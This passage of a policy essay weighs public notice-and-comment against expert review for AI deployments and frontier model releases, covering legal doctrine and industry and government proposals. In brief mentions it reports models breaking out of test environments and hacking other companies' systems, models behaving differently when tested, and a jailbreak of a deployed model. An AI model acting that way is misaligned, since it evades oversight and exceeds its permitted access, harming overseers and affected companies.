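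Calo and Citron conclude more broadly that legislatures let agencies make policy because agencies have expertise and can adapt, and that an agency that can't explain its own software has given up both. A comment period wouldn't supply the expertise, but it might reveal sooner that the agency lacks it.

This argument doesn't apply directly to a private model, because a company that writes rules for its chatbot isn't amending any law. It applies better to the government's role in releases. The Center for American Progress describes the clearance of GPT-5.6 in July as "formalizing the practice of government approval" for frontier models. If officials now decide which models the public may have by a standard they haven't published, they are making policy without procedure, much as Colorado's programmers did. This complaint is more political than legal, since section 553 probably doesn't apply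 to a voluntary framework.

### What affected people know

Supporters of public comment make four arguments, often without distinguishing them: that affected people have useful knowledge, that they are owed a say, that decisions improve when decision-makers have to answer them, and that the process leaves a record others can test. A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others.

The argument from knowledge works only if affected people know relevant things that the developer doesn't and couldn't easily find out another way, and if they can express them in time and in a usable form. All of this is plausible for a county welfare algorithm. The recipients know their own conditions, there may be only a few thousand of them, and they can picture what a cut in hours would mean.

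Inviting comment doesn't ensure that an agency learns what people know. Reisman and colleagues cite a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment didn't anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents later won a multi-million-dollar settlement. The example supports asking residents, but environmental reviews normally included public comment already.

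People may also lack the time or training to put what they know in a form an agency will use. Caputo proposes that agencies offer an AI system that explains a proposed rule, answers questions about a person's own circumstances and helps turn a worry into an effective comment. Such a system would help most when commenters have specific knowledge to share.

For a general-purpose model, people often don't have such knowledge yet. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) contrasts asking a high-school teacher whether a model should put being respectful above conveying clear intentions with asking what could go wrong with an AI tutor in the teacher's own classroom. The teacher is an expert on the second question but has little more to offer than anyone else on the first. A notice about a new frontier model would mostly invite answers to questions like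 the first.

### Whether people who bear a risk are owed a say

The moral argument is that a deployment imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, that those people are therefore owed some influence over it, and that a comment period gives them enough influence to meet that obligation. This argument doesn't depend on commenters knowing anything useful.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes the more practical argument that people accept power when they can see who wrote the rules, follow the reasons and challenge the results. Social media companies gave people unprecedented ways to speak and organise, but the public still questioned their right to set the rules. Abiri thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could meet the same resistance. Abiri also counts frontier developers among the private companies that now govern, because the rules they build into their models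 affect what people everywhere can say and do.

However, people may accept a decision that is wrong. Abiri also reports research in China in which legal formalities alone made respondents see policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. Giving people a voice and treating them respectfully had a larger effect. A developer could likewise use a comment period to make a bad release more acceptable without improving it.

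A comment period can also open too late, after an agency has decided to have a system, and then people have a say only over its details. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score families when someone reports possible child abuse. In its documents, the county calls community engagement a priority but treats service providers as the community, and the process had filtered out objections to the system's basic premise before participation began.

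When an AI system has a billion users, more people bear its risks and have a stronger moral claim to be consulted, but public comment becomes a weaker way to meet that claim. Each person's comment is one among perhaps millions, and many users live outside the country whose agency reads them. When nearly everyone is affected, the affected community is also roughly the electorate, which raises the question of why public comments should represent it better than a legislature does. The best answer is probably that voters in an election weigh many issues at once and seldom decide based on a particular model.

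### The duty to answer

Requiring developers and agencies to answer public comments can improve a decision even if hardly anyone comments. This assumes that they will overlook or play down problems if nobody makes them respond, that a specific objection will force them to examine the problem, and that someone will penalise an empty reply. One good objection is enough, so the commenters needn't be representative of the public.

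In Arkansas, officials admitted that they didn't know how their system worked. They would have had to find out to answer a question about amputees. Idaho's health agency had a similar budget tool for home care, and when lawyers questioned its staff under oath, everyone said that someone else was responsible. The court found that over 18% of the records behind the tool had missing or implausible entries. If officials had been required to sign a public reply about the quality of their data, they might have checked it earlier.

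This argument applies fairly well to frontier models. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, reports that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them. Such a change would at least be more awkward if the developer had to explain it to critics before its next release.

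A general-purpose model attracts an almost unlimited range of objections. One commenter may fear that landlords will use it to screen out certain tenants, another that students will stop learning to write. The developer could answer both by pointing to its usage policy. A court or regulator would need to decide which objections were significant and what counted as a real answer. Judges have had decades to work that out for regulations, but they would be starting from scratch with models.

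### A record that others can test

The argument for a docket depends on two assumptions, that important facts would otherwise stay hidden and that courts, journalists or researchers would use them if they were public. There is good evidence for the first. Faculty and students at the University of Maryland asked all fifty states for records about algorithms that predict reoffending. The replies varied too much to compare easily, and the students sometimes had to explain to records officials what such algorithms were. In Arkansas, De Liban's side told the court that it had spent hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars on a system for which the state had published no standards.

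Of the four arguments, this one applies most easily to a model with a billion users, because it requires only a few capable readers and no one has to identify an affected community. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected to the unpublished federal framework on these grounds, saying that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" that companies meet.

But Ibrahim's concern is mainly an argument for publication. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Beyer, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to require public information about models' training data and algorithms. That would meet much of the concern without a comment period. Comments would add a dated public record of the warnings a developer had received, making it harder to claim after an accident that nobody had foreseen it.

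### Who is affected by a general-purpose model?

The people affected by a frontier model include those who use it, those on whom others use it (such as patients, tenants and job applicants), and those who never encounter it but could suffer from a cyberattack or lose work because of it. A county can list the families that its software will score, but nobody can list the second group in advance, because other companies will invent many of the model's uses after release.

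Suresh and colleagues describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant to be almost universally applicable. They reviewed how developers had taken outside input, including through paid raters, public votes on a model's principles and red-teaming. In most cases, developers consulted people but decided for themselves what to do with the input.

Anthropic once asked a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model. The company kept the principles with wide agreement and dropped the more controversial ones, such as those on whether the model should put individual or collective good first. That is a reasonable way to write one set of rules for everybody, but it leaves out the questions on which communities differ.

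Suresh and colleagues blame the ceiling partly on companies having little incentive to share control, and partly on the models being general-purpose. A law could change the incentives but would leave the models general-purpose, so even a nonprofit or public developer would have trouble finding the right people to ask.

In reply, they propose moving participation closer to particular uses. They would add a layer above the general model for each field, such as medicine or journalism, where organisations like patient groups or unions develop shared data, tests and rules. Individual applications would sit on top of these layers. In their hypothetical example of software that transcribes medical appointments, patient groups pool recordings of different accents and dialects and identify risks to test for. Each clinic's patients and staff then decide whether they want the software at all. A specialist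 in the field helped develop the example.

The same approach would make notices more useful. A midwife would have almost nothing to say about a notice that a company is about to release a more capable model, but she could say a lot about one stating that hospitals in her state will use the model to write up antenatal appointments and giving its error rates for different accents. Notices could also be limited to a place, such as a city where a company is testing a service, or to a group, such as children using a companion chatbot.

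Notices limited to particular uses have two weaknesses. A developer or customer could name only the harmless uses, so the law would have to treat a move into a new listed use as a new deployment. Some of the gravest risks, such as theft of the model or help with a cyberattack, also come with the model's general capability rather than any one use. A procedure built around uses would leave those risks for others to address.

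People also need a way to object later, because some uses can't be foreseen. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic control includes the ability to revoke consent, and that the public therefore needs a way to raise problems collectively after a system is in use. Such reporting would include people whom no advance notice could have identified, but it would come too late for an open-weight model.

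### Who wants this for frontier models?

Few people have called for public comment on each frontier release. Among recent proposals, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) comes closest. It calls for paid community steering bodies for high-risk deployments, and for affected groups to have authority over what evaluators test and the thresholds for deployment. This is more demanding than notice and comment because the groups would hold some of the power to decide. Identifying those groups would also become a more serious problem, since someone would have to choose who sat on the steering bodies for a model that affects nearly everyone.

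Under Abiri's proposal, the public would help write the rules that a family of models must follow, but wouldn't comment afresh on every release. Abiri also wants advance notice of material changes and a duty to respond to petitions for amendment.

Other critics of the present system mostly want stronger control by experts, regulators or courts. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models, by analogy with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five developers to stop them from developing advanced systems that could spread the means for biological and cyber attacks (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). A procedure that lets a company go ahead once it has answered its critics has limited appeal for groups that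 want development to stop.

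## The case against public comment on each deployment

Some opponents of public comment on each deployment want the government to act faster against dangerous models, while others want it to have no power to act at all. Most of the opponents who wrote about AI releases in 2025 and 2026 were arguing against government approval rather than public comment, so their arguments apply only to the extent that a comment period would work like an approval.

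### Procedure and the capacity to govern

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, attacked the habit of adding steps to government decisions in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). Bagley thinks lawyers overstate how much strict procedure legitimizes the power of unelected officials and stops narrow interests from taking over agencies. He argues that it can also make agencies less legitimate and easier to take over. An agency that can't get anything done commands little respect, and a process with many steps favours whoever can pay lawyers to attend all of them.

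In a post of the same name on the law blog Notice & Comment, Bagley wrote that the main target was "my friends on the left". Republicans had proposed several bills that would add to agencies' procedural burdens, knowing that this would hamstring the agencies. Bagley wanted to know why people who favour active government defend similar burdens.

Bagley's argument has since spread beyond law schools. "Abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka have embraced it, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. They think rules meant to make government open and accountable have become a major barrier to the changes liberals want, and they often cite environmental review as an example. Justice Kavanaugh made a similar complaint in the Utah railway case, writing that opponents had turned a modest procedural requirement into a tool for stopping or slowing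 projects.

All these writers assume that an added step usually causes more delay and work than its contribution to the decision justifies. That is a serious worry for a public agency's own AI systems. A welfare office that wanted software to clear a backlog would have to write a notice, wait for comments and answer them, all while claimants waited. A vendor that had lost the contract could prolong the process for its own ends. The best reply is probably that skipping a step saves time only if the decision survives. Arkansas never properly explained its home-care algorithm to the public, and a court then stopped the state from using it.

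The effect of a comment period for private models depends on whom it delays. Bagley is mostly concerned with agencies that want to restrain companies, and when procedure slows such an agency, the companies carry on as before. A comment period attached to MONITOR's approvals would delay the developer. But Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. If the Secretary had to take comments before using those powers, a dangerous model could stay in use in the meantime, and its developer would have a reason to prolong the process. Bagley's argument therefore supports exempting emergency orders from prior comment, even if ordinary releases require it.

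Delay also hurts some developers more than others. On the day Trump signed the June order, Kristian Stout warned in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even a voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies. A duty to answer thousands of comments could have the same effect, since a university spin-off, unlike OpenAI, can't hire people to do it. Legislators could exempt small developers, as California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, but the exemption would then cover small developers' open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released.

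### Finding harms in use

Supporters of "permissionless innovation" think people should be free to try a new technology without asking anyone first, and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a leading advocate. In an article that the advocacy group Encode reposted, he describes American policy on computing as "much more ex-post and responsive in character", meaning that the government penalises companies after harm happens rather than making them prove safety beforehand.

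Part of the argument is that nobody can foresee most of what people will do with a general-purpose model, and that commenters are no better at it than the developer. A month of use by millions of people will reveal faults that public comments would not. The developer can then retrain the model, customers can leave, and injured people can sue. Suresh and colleagues' example of the teacher and the AI tutor gives this view some support.

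Opponents also argue that delay hurts some people without their knowing it. Marchand, in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, compares approval of AI models with the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Officials could hold back a service that would save patients' lives on a hunch that it might one day give bad information. A cautious agency might also refuse a model that gives professional advice, for fear of upsetting licensing boards or industry groups. A comment period would give those boards and groups a formal chance to object, while patients who had never heard of the service would probably stay silent.

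An article in Lawfare adds that new ideas build on old ones, so slower innovation now means slower progress later. It also warns that legislators often present a new law as an experiment but seldom repeal it. A comment procedure that proved useless might therefore last for decades. Legislators could give it an expiry date, which would at least force them to look at the results.

All of this works only if someone notices the harm in time, traces it to the model and can undo it. That is fairly realistic when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw even a leading model, change it and release it again. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Fable, one of its models covered by the export controls of June. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable, even those living in the United States,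 and Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the model down. Some weeks later it brought Fable back with new safeguards.

A developer can't withdraw or correct every copy of an open-weight model after publication. If it discovers a dangerous fault, it can offer a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the fault will keep the old one. Some harms are irreversible even when the developer can switch the model off, such as an epidemic that a hosted model helped someone start. Lawsuits are also of little use when the damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

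Mark and Scher (2025) make a more general version of this reply in *Governing AI R&D*. Governments have usually regulated new dangers after a catastrophe. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and Congress reformed banking only after unemployment had peaked at 10% in the Great Recession. Mark and Scher worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. They argue that if such a system surpassed human intelligence, there might be no chance to recover and legislate afterwards.

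Even hosted models become harder to withdraw as more people rely on them. Londoño complains that sudden government action can disrupt businesses around the world that use these products. That is a fair criticism of how officials handled Fable, but it is also a reason to hear objections before launch, when fewer people depend on the model.

Irreversibility is a strong reason to check a model before release, but it isn't by itself a reason to ask the public. A government laboratory could catch a dangerous capability by testing an open-weight model in secret, so the case for public comment also depends on outsiders noticing something the testers missed. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to Marchand's patients.

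### Notice without permission

Advocates of comment can also say that a developer required to give notice would not need permission. Once it had answered the serious objections, it could release its model even if people still disagreed. *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed that appeared the day before Trump signed the June order, attacks the expectation that innovators should wait for the government to "review, classify, or bless" their work. A notice requirement alone would not require the government's approval.

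Opponents doubt that the requirement would stay limited to notice and comment. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, cites China, where an algorithm registry and safety reviews began as a light requirement that applied after deployment. Regulators gradually began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its loyalty to "core socialist values", and registration became a licence. American courts would make such a shift harder. Still, the June order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, and ten days later the government was using export controls against Anthropic. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

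These critics worry most about the leverage that officials gain over companies. An administration that can hold up a developer's revenue can extract concessions from it or punish it for its politics. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) also warns of politicisation. Londoño thinks the danger is greater with AI than with other products because people use AI to express themselves.

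Yet Londoño concedes that a formal vetting regime set up by Congress, though undesirable, would be better than what the White House has now. Officials would have to publish their reasons, and industry and scientists could criticise them and appeal. In the Fable case, Anthropic negotiated privately to have the controls lifted, and the public learned from the press about the alleged flaw that led to them. This is a good argument for a docket, although the critics Londoño has in mind are companies and scientists, not the general public.

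The distinction between notice and permission also becomes less clear once someone enforces the duty to answer comments. If a judge could stop a release because the developer had answered its critics badly, the developer would in effect need the judge's permission. A legislature could avoid that by using only fines, as California does for its publication requirements, although a fine may do little to deter a company with billions in revenue.

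### Prior restraint

American law treats stopping a publication differently from punishing someone for it afterwards. Courts presume that an order or law forbidding speech in advance, called a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. If the government has to wait until after publication, the public at least gets to see the words before anyone is punished for them.

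In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The usual test comes from Justice Stewart's opinion and asks whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. In 1979 a federal judge found a danger that serious and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

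Critics have applied this doctrine to AI for some time. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, whose statement the blogger thezvi reprinted in *RTFB*, called an earlier licensing proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". The Center for Data Innovation compares model approval with the much narrower review that former national security officials must go through before publishing a book. Even that review has led to years of disputes over delay and lawful speech.

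The objection works only if releasing a model is a form of speech. Courts have come closest to that question in cases about software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said this required an arms-export licence. A district court and then the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with him because programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another. The appeals court did not extend its ruling to object code, the version written for machines, and its decision is not binding precedent.

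Later courts were more cautious. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is expressive but said judges should also consider what the code can do. The Second Circuit took a similar view in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Mark and Scher report that courts have also upheld restrictions on code for making untraceable "ghost guns". These cases suggest a court might accept limits on publishing a dangerous model even if it considered the model speech.

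Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are more like object code than source code, because engineers don't read them to learn each other's ideas. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which people write and discuss, but not the weights. A critic could reply that a language model's whole function is to express things, so a court can't neatly separate the weights from the expression.

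Users may have rights here too. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. Mark and Scher think the text that people generate with a model is probably protected as their own speech, though the model has no rights of its own. When they wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not ruled on software as speech or on the output of language models.

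The government may sometimes require a licence even for protected speech. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the official must decide promptly, a court must be able to review the decision, and the government must justify a refusal. The rules must also contain clear standards. A permit system that doesn't depend on content, such as one for events in a public park, need not include all of these safeguards. Mark and Scher think a licence based on tests for dangerous capabilities could survive a constitutional challenge. They distinguish it from real censorship, such as the refusal of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

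Public comment would probably make such a licence harder to defend. An official who had to wait for comments and reply to them would decide less promptly. Many commenters would also object to what a model says about abortion or immigration, and an official who acted on those objections would be restricting speech because of its content. Courts allow that only when the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling interest. The official would therefore have to disregard many of the comments, perhaps including the ones people felt most strongly about.

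Of the current proposals, MONITOR is most clearly open to this objection, because it would bar developers from publishing an advanced open-weight model without approval. The SAFE draft is less clear-cut, but someone who wanted to publish weights could reasonably call its tests and standards a licence too. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors, describes its emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That description is close to Justice Stewart's test, but the draft's ordinary power to block a release appears to be wider.

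A duty only to give notice would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher cite a Second Circuit decision that upheld a requirement for sellers of trading software to register with the commodities regulator. But a compulsory waiting period would still delay publication, and the government would be forcing the developer to speak by requiring the notice. The Cato Institute has objected even to a bill with light federal rules, arguing that compliance duties push developers to narrow the range of lawful speech they treat as safe. It wanted those duties limited to a short list of catastrophic harms. A notice limited to those harms would leave out most of what affected communities want to discuss.

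The free-speech objection doesn't apply to public agencies, which have no free-speech right to use an algorithm on benefit claimants. Comment is also easiest to organise for their deployments.

### Leaving the decision to experts

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI want much stricter control of releases but don't think open comment would help. They most want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and whether its safeguards hold. Answering these questions requires access to the model and specialist training. Members of the public who have neither can tell reviewers that the risk is frightening, but reviewers already know this.

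The June order already bases review on measurement. An article in Just Security that favours a stronger regime calls the order's classified benchmark a good foundation because it could show when a model's hacking skills had crossed a dangerous threshold. If the decision depends on a test score, people who can't run the test have little to add.

The other concern is that public comment takes time and staff. Mark and Scher, who want the government to be able to keep dangerous models off the market, expect the limits on agency rulemaking to be the largest obstacle to an approval system. They fear that officials would move too slowly to keep up with the technology. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and answering comments would take them away from testing. Other staff could sort the comments, but only the evaluators could answer the good ones.

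This argument depends on the chosen experts finding the problems that matter. The Fable episode is some evidence that they may not. According to Londoño, Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. Another private company then warned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. But that company had the skill to test a model, so the episode supports wider expert access more than comment from everyone.

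People without special training can sometimes supply facts too. Jacobs says that models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Staff at a hacked company can report what happened on their network even if they know nothing about machine learning. Their reports would be useful before the developer released the next version, and a docket is one way to collect them.

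Urgency is a better argument for stopping a model quickly than for releasing one quickly. If officials think a model is about to cause a disaster, they should be able to act first and take comments later. A developer rarely has an equally good reason to skip the comment period, except perhaps when defenders need a new model to fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

Experts have no special authority over how much risk is worth taking. They may be able to estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but everyone who would bear that risk should have a say in whether the benefits justify it. Their answer probably wouldn't change much from one model to the next, so the public could help set a limit once without being asked again at every release.

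## The case for comment on standards and expert review of each model

One option between public comment on every release and no comment at all is to divide the work between the public and experts. The public would comment on standards that specify which models need review, which tests evaluators run, what results are unacceptable, and which safeguards can make up for a bad result. Experts would then apply the standards to each model and publish their findings. A new model would lead to a new comment period only if it showed that the standards needed to change.

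Evaluators can run a trial to estimate, for example, how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. They give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well the groups do on harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Researchers call the difference "uplift". An agency could propose a limit on uplift, take comments on it and explain its choice. Evaluators would then run the trial on each new model and compare the result with the limit.

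This division fits existing American law fairly well, because notice and comment is already the normal procedure for binding standards. The agency would have to answer objections only once for all the models the standards covered. Clear criteria would also make a licence easier to defend under the First Amendment.

Part of the arrangement already exists in voluntary form. In November, a NIST centre called CAISSI, apparently CAISI under a new name, asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The public has 90 days to comment, until 22 February 2027. But the draft doesn't settle how much uplift is too much. And because it recommends practices rather than setting a rule, the centre has no legal duty to answer the comments.

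### The coalition's letter

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. The signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, but also Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, and the R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer argues against making developers prove safety in advance. They evidently agree that the rules for reviewing models shouldn't be secret, even though they disagree about whether the government should review models at all.

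The signatories wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but they didn't ask for a say on individual models. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security.

The signatories argued that if only the largest companies know the standards, a smaller laboratory can't prepare for the review, and the framework may favour models the large companies have already built. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own rules for frontier AI without full access to the ones the administration was using.

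The letter makes a stronger case for publication than for comment. The signatories said the government should develop the framework "in a transparent manner", which could mean a comment period or something much less formal. The agencies had finished the framework by then, so any comments would have come afterward, as they do under an interim final rule. Those comments would still be useful, since the agencies can easily change a voluntary framework.

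Requests for government records are a poor substitute for public comment. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the policy and sued to get it, and the government responded with 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Even a more generous response would have been limited, because the law on records requests requires an agency to hand over documents but not to explain why it chose a particular threshold.

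### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

Both companies published plans for federal regulation in June. Neither plan includes public comment on individual releases. The plans differ more on whether anyone outside the company could stop a release.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) critiques OpenAI's plan of the same name clause by clause. Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a model. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline because it was short of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would therefore constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a short extension instead.

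Under the plan, CAISI would also develop some of its most important measurements with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that those companies hold much of the expertise, but argues that whoever defines a test also defines what counts as dangerous. If industry wrote the tests, even a neutral law would in effect be industry's law. Khan points out that an agency normally has to use notice and comment to change binding requirements, but OpenAI left this process out. Notice and comment would help outsiders resist capture, in which regulated companies dominate the process, and would help companies plan.

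Khan's argument affects which standards the public should see. An agency could put the limit on uplift in a rule and the method of measuring uplift in guidance, which it can change without taking comments. The agency could then update test methods faster, and they go out of date quickly. But a strict limit would mean little if the test were easy to pass, so people who cared about the limit would need to comment on the method too.

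Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) gives outside evaluators a larger role. Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, plus a document about each model that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards than earlier ones. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the models and publish a review. The evaluator would have to say whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's view of the risk.

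Anthropic also proposes a useful test for redactions. A member of the public should be able to reach roughly the same overall conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. This standard is demanding, and the evaluator could say when a report fell short of it.

The framework lists several ways to stop a dangerous model without recommending one. An agency could fine the developer, forbid further deployments or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It might need to go to court first. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that the risk was significant, and not on its own opinion of the risk.

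The public's clearest chance to take part is an annual review, with input from civil society, of the criteria for which developers the law covers. Anthropic adds that an agency could make rules, with procedural safeguards, to keep the guidance current. The company doesn't specify those safeguards, but they could include public comment on the tests.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it was considerably weaker. Evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause, but the draft didn't mention the harm of releasing it.

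The bill would also never have let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Without standards there would have been no rulemaking, and the public would have lost its main opportunity to comment. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the June framework, which proposed published standards for evaluators.

After a few days of public criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the bill's override of state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. The critics were mostly AI policy specialists, who could respond only because someone leaked the text.

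| Proposal | Who evaluates? | Who can stop a release? | Where does the public come in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI before release; an outside auditor every year | Only the developer | It can read the findings and the developer's response |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | It can read the reports and reviews; civil society advises each year on which developers to cover |
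| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | There are no federal standards to comment on |

Evaluators could publish results under any of these proposals, as the government has done before. NIST's news page lists a joint US-UK pre-deployment test of a model and later assessments of several Chinese models. CAISI assessed the Chinese open-weight models only after their release.

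### What happened to earlier comments

The middle position assumes that comments can improve standards. Governments have already taken comments on several AI policies and guides, though it is often hard to tell what difference the comments made.

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asked the public about the risks and benefits of open-weight models. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) gave people 30 days to respond. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* records that the agency received 332 comments. The agency also talked to interested groups directly. That July it recommended that the government not restrict publishing weights for now, but monitor the risks and prepare to respond to them.

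The agency had asked questions instead of publishing a draft, so nobody can compare its position before and after the comments. It may have learned a lot from them or reached the conclusion it was already leaning towards. The report did influence the next consultation, in which industry groups cited it.

That consultation, on NIST's guide to managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models (AI 800-1), offers better evidence because there are two drafts. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, published the first in July 2024 and a revised version in January 2025. More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented between the two, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

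The clearest change was in whom the guide addressed. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), focused on the company that first develops a model. Other parties, such as companies that build products on that model, were "not the focus of this document". The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, objected to that passage and asked NIST either to cover everyone involved or to relieve developers of responsibility for what others did with their models. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, also complained that the draft neglected the rest of the supply chain.

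The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), added a section on eight kinds of participant, including cloud companies, app stores, outside auditors and the public. NIST listed this section among the main updates and said that outside input had strengthened the guide. Since the section also addresses the objection, the comments very probably caused at least this change.

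Other changes are harder to judge. Commenters asked NIST to consider marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. NIST had already told developers to make that comparison in the first draft, but in the second it made the comparison part of the guide's stated scope. The change is sensible in many cases, since there is little point in restricting a model for repeating information people can find in a library. But the second draft counts existing models among those tools. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one could seem acceptable while the total risk kept rising.

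The institute also made the guide less demanding in places. In the first draft, it told developers to identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable and to set a threshold for each threat. In the second, it told them instead to match a model's expected capabilities to suitable safeguards. It changed the goal of preventing model theft to preventing unauthorised access "if necessary", which makes more sense for open-weight models because their developers give them away. It isn't clear which comments, if any, led the institute to drop the instruction about unacceptable risk.

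The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. NIST's changes also had support outside industry. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety rules, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier suggestions.

The institute took comments on the second draft until March 2025 but doesn't appear to have published a final version. Even good comments can therefore end in a draft that nobody has to follow. The institute also refused confidential comments, according to the Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025). That kept the docket open to everyone, but a company that had found a serious weakness in its own safeguards couldn't safely include the details.

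The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has more legal weight because the AI Office uses it in applying the AI Act. CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that independent experts wrote the code over several drafts with about 1,000 participants. The participants sent written comments and attended working groups, and the European Commission planned separate workshops for the models' developers.

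In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, the experts said feedback had led to "substantial changes". Several civil society groups objected to the direction of the changes. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in three of the working groups, complained that the draft moved further from the AI Act's aims on transparency and fundamental rights. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, quoted in Creatives Unite's *The AI Code of Practice of The EU Focuses on Transparency*, said developers could still choose whether to deal with the most serious risks to fundamental rights.

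The consumer organisation BEUC was more positive about the process and said it was grateful for a workshop with civil society. The example of an improvement in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* was a requirement that developers keep a form describing each model for ten years after withdrawing the model. This is useful to investigators but a modest gain for consumers after three drafts.

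These consultations show that comments can change AI standards, but not that comments reliably make the standards safer or fairer. The comments also came mainly from organisations with staff who could read long technical drafts. Someone who wants the standards to reflect what ordinary people think about risk might prefer to ask a sample of the public.

### Asking a sample of the public

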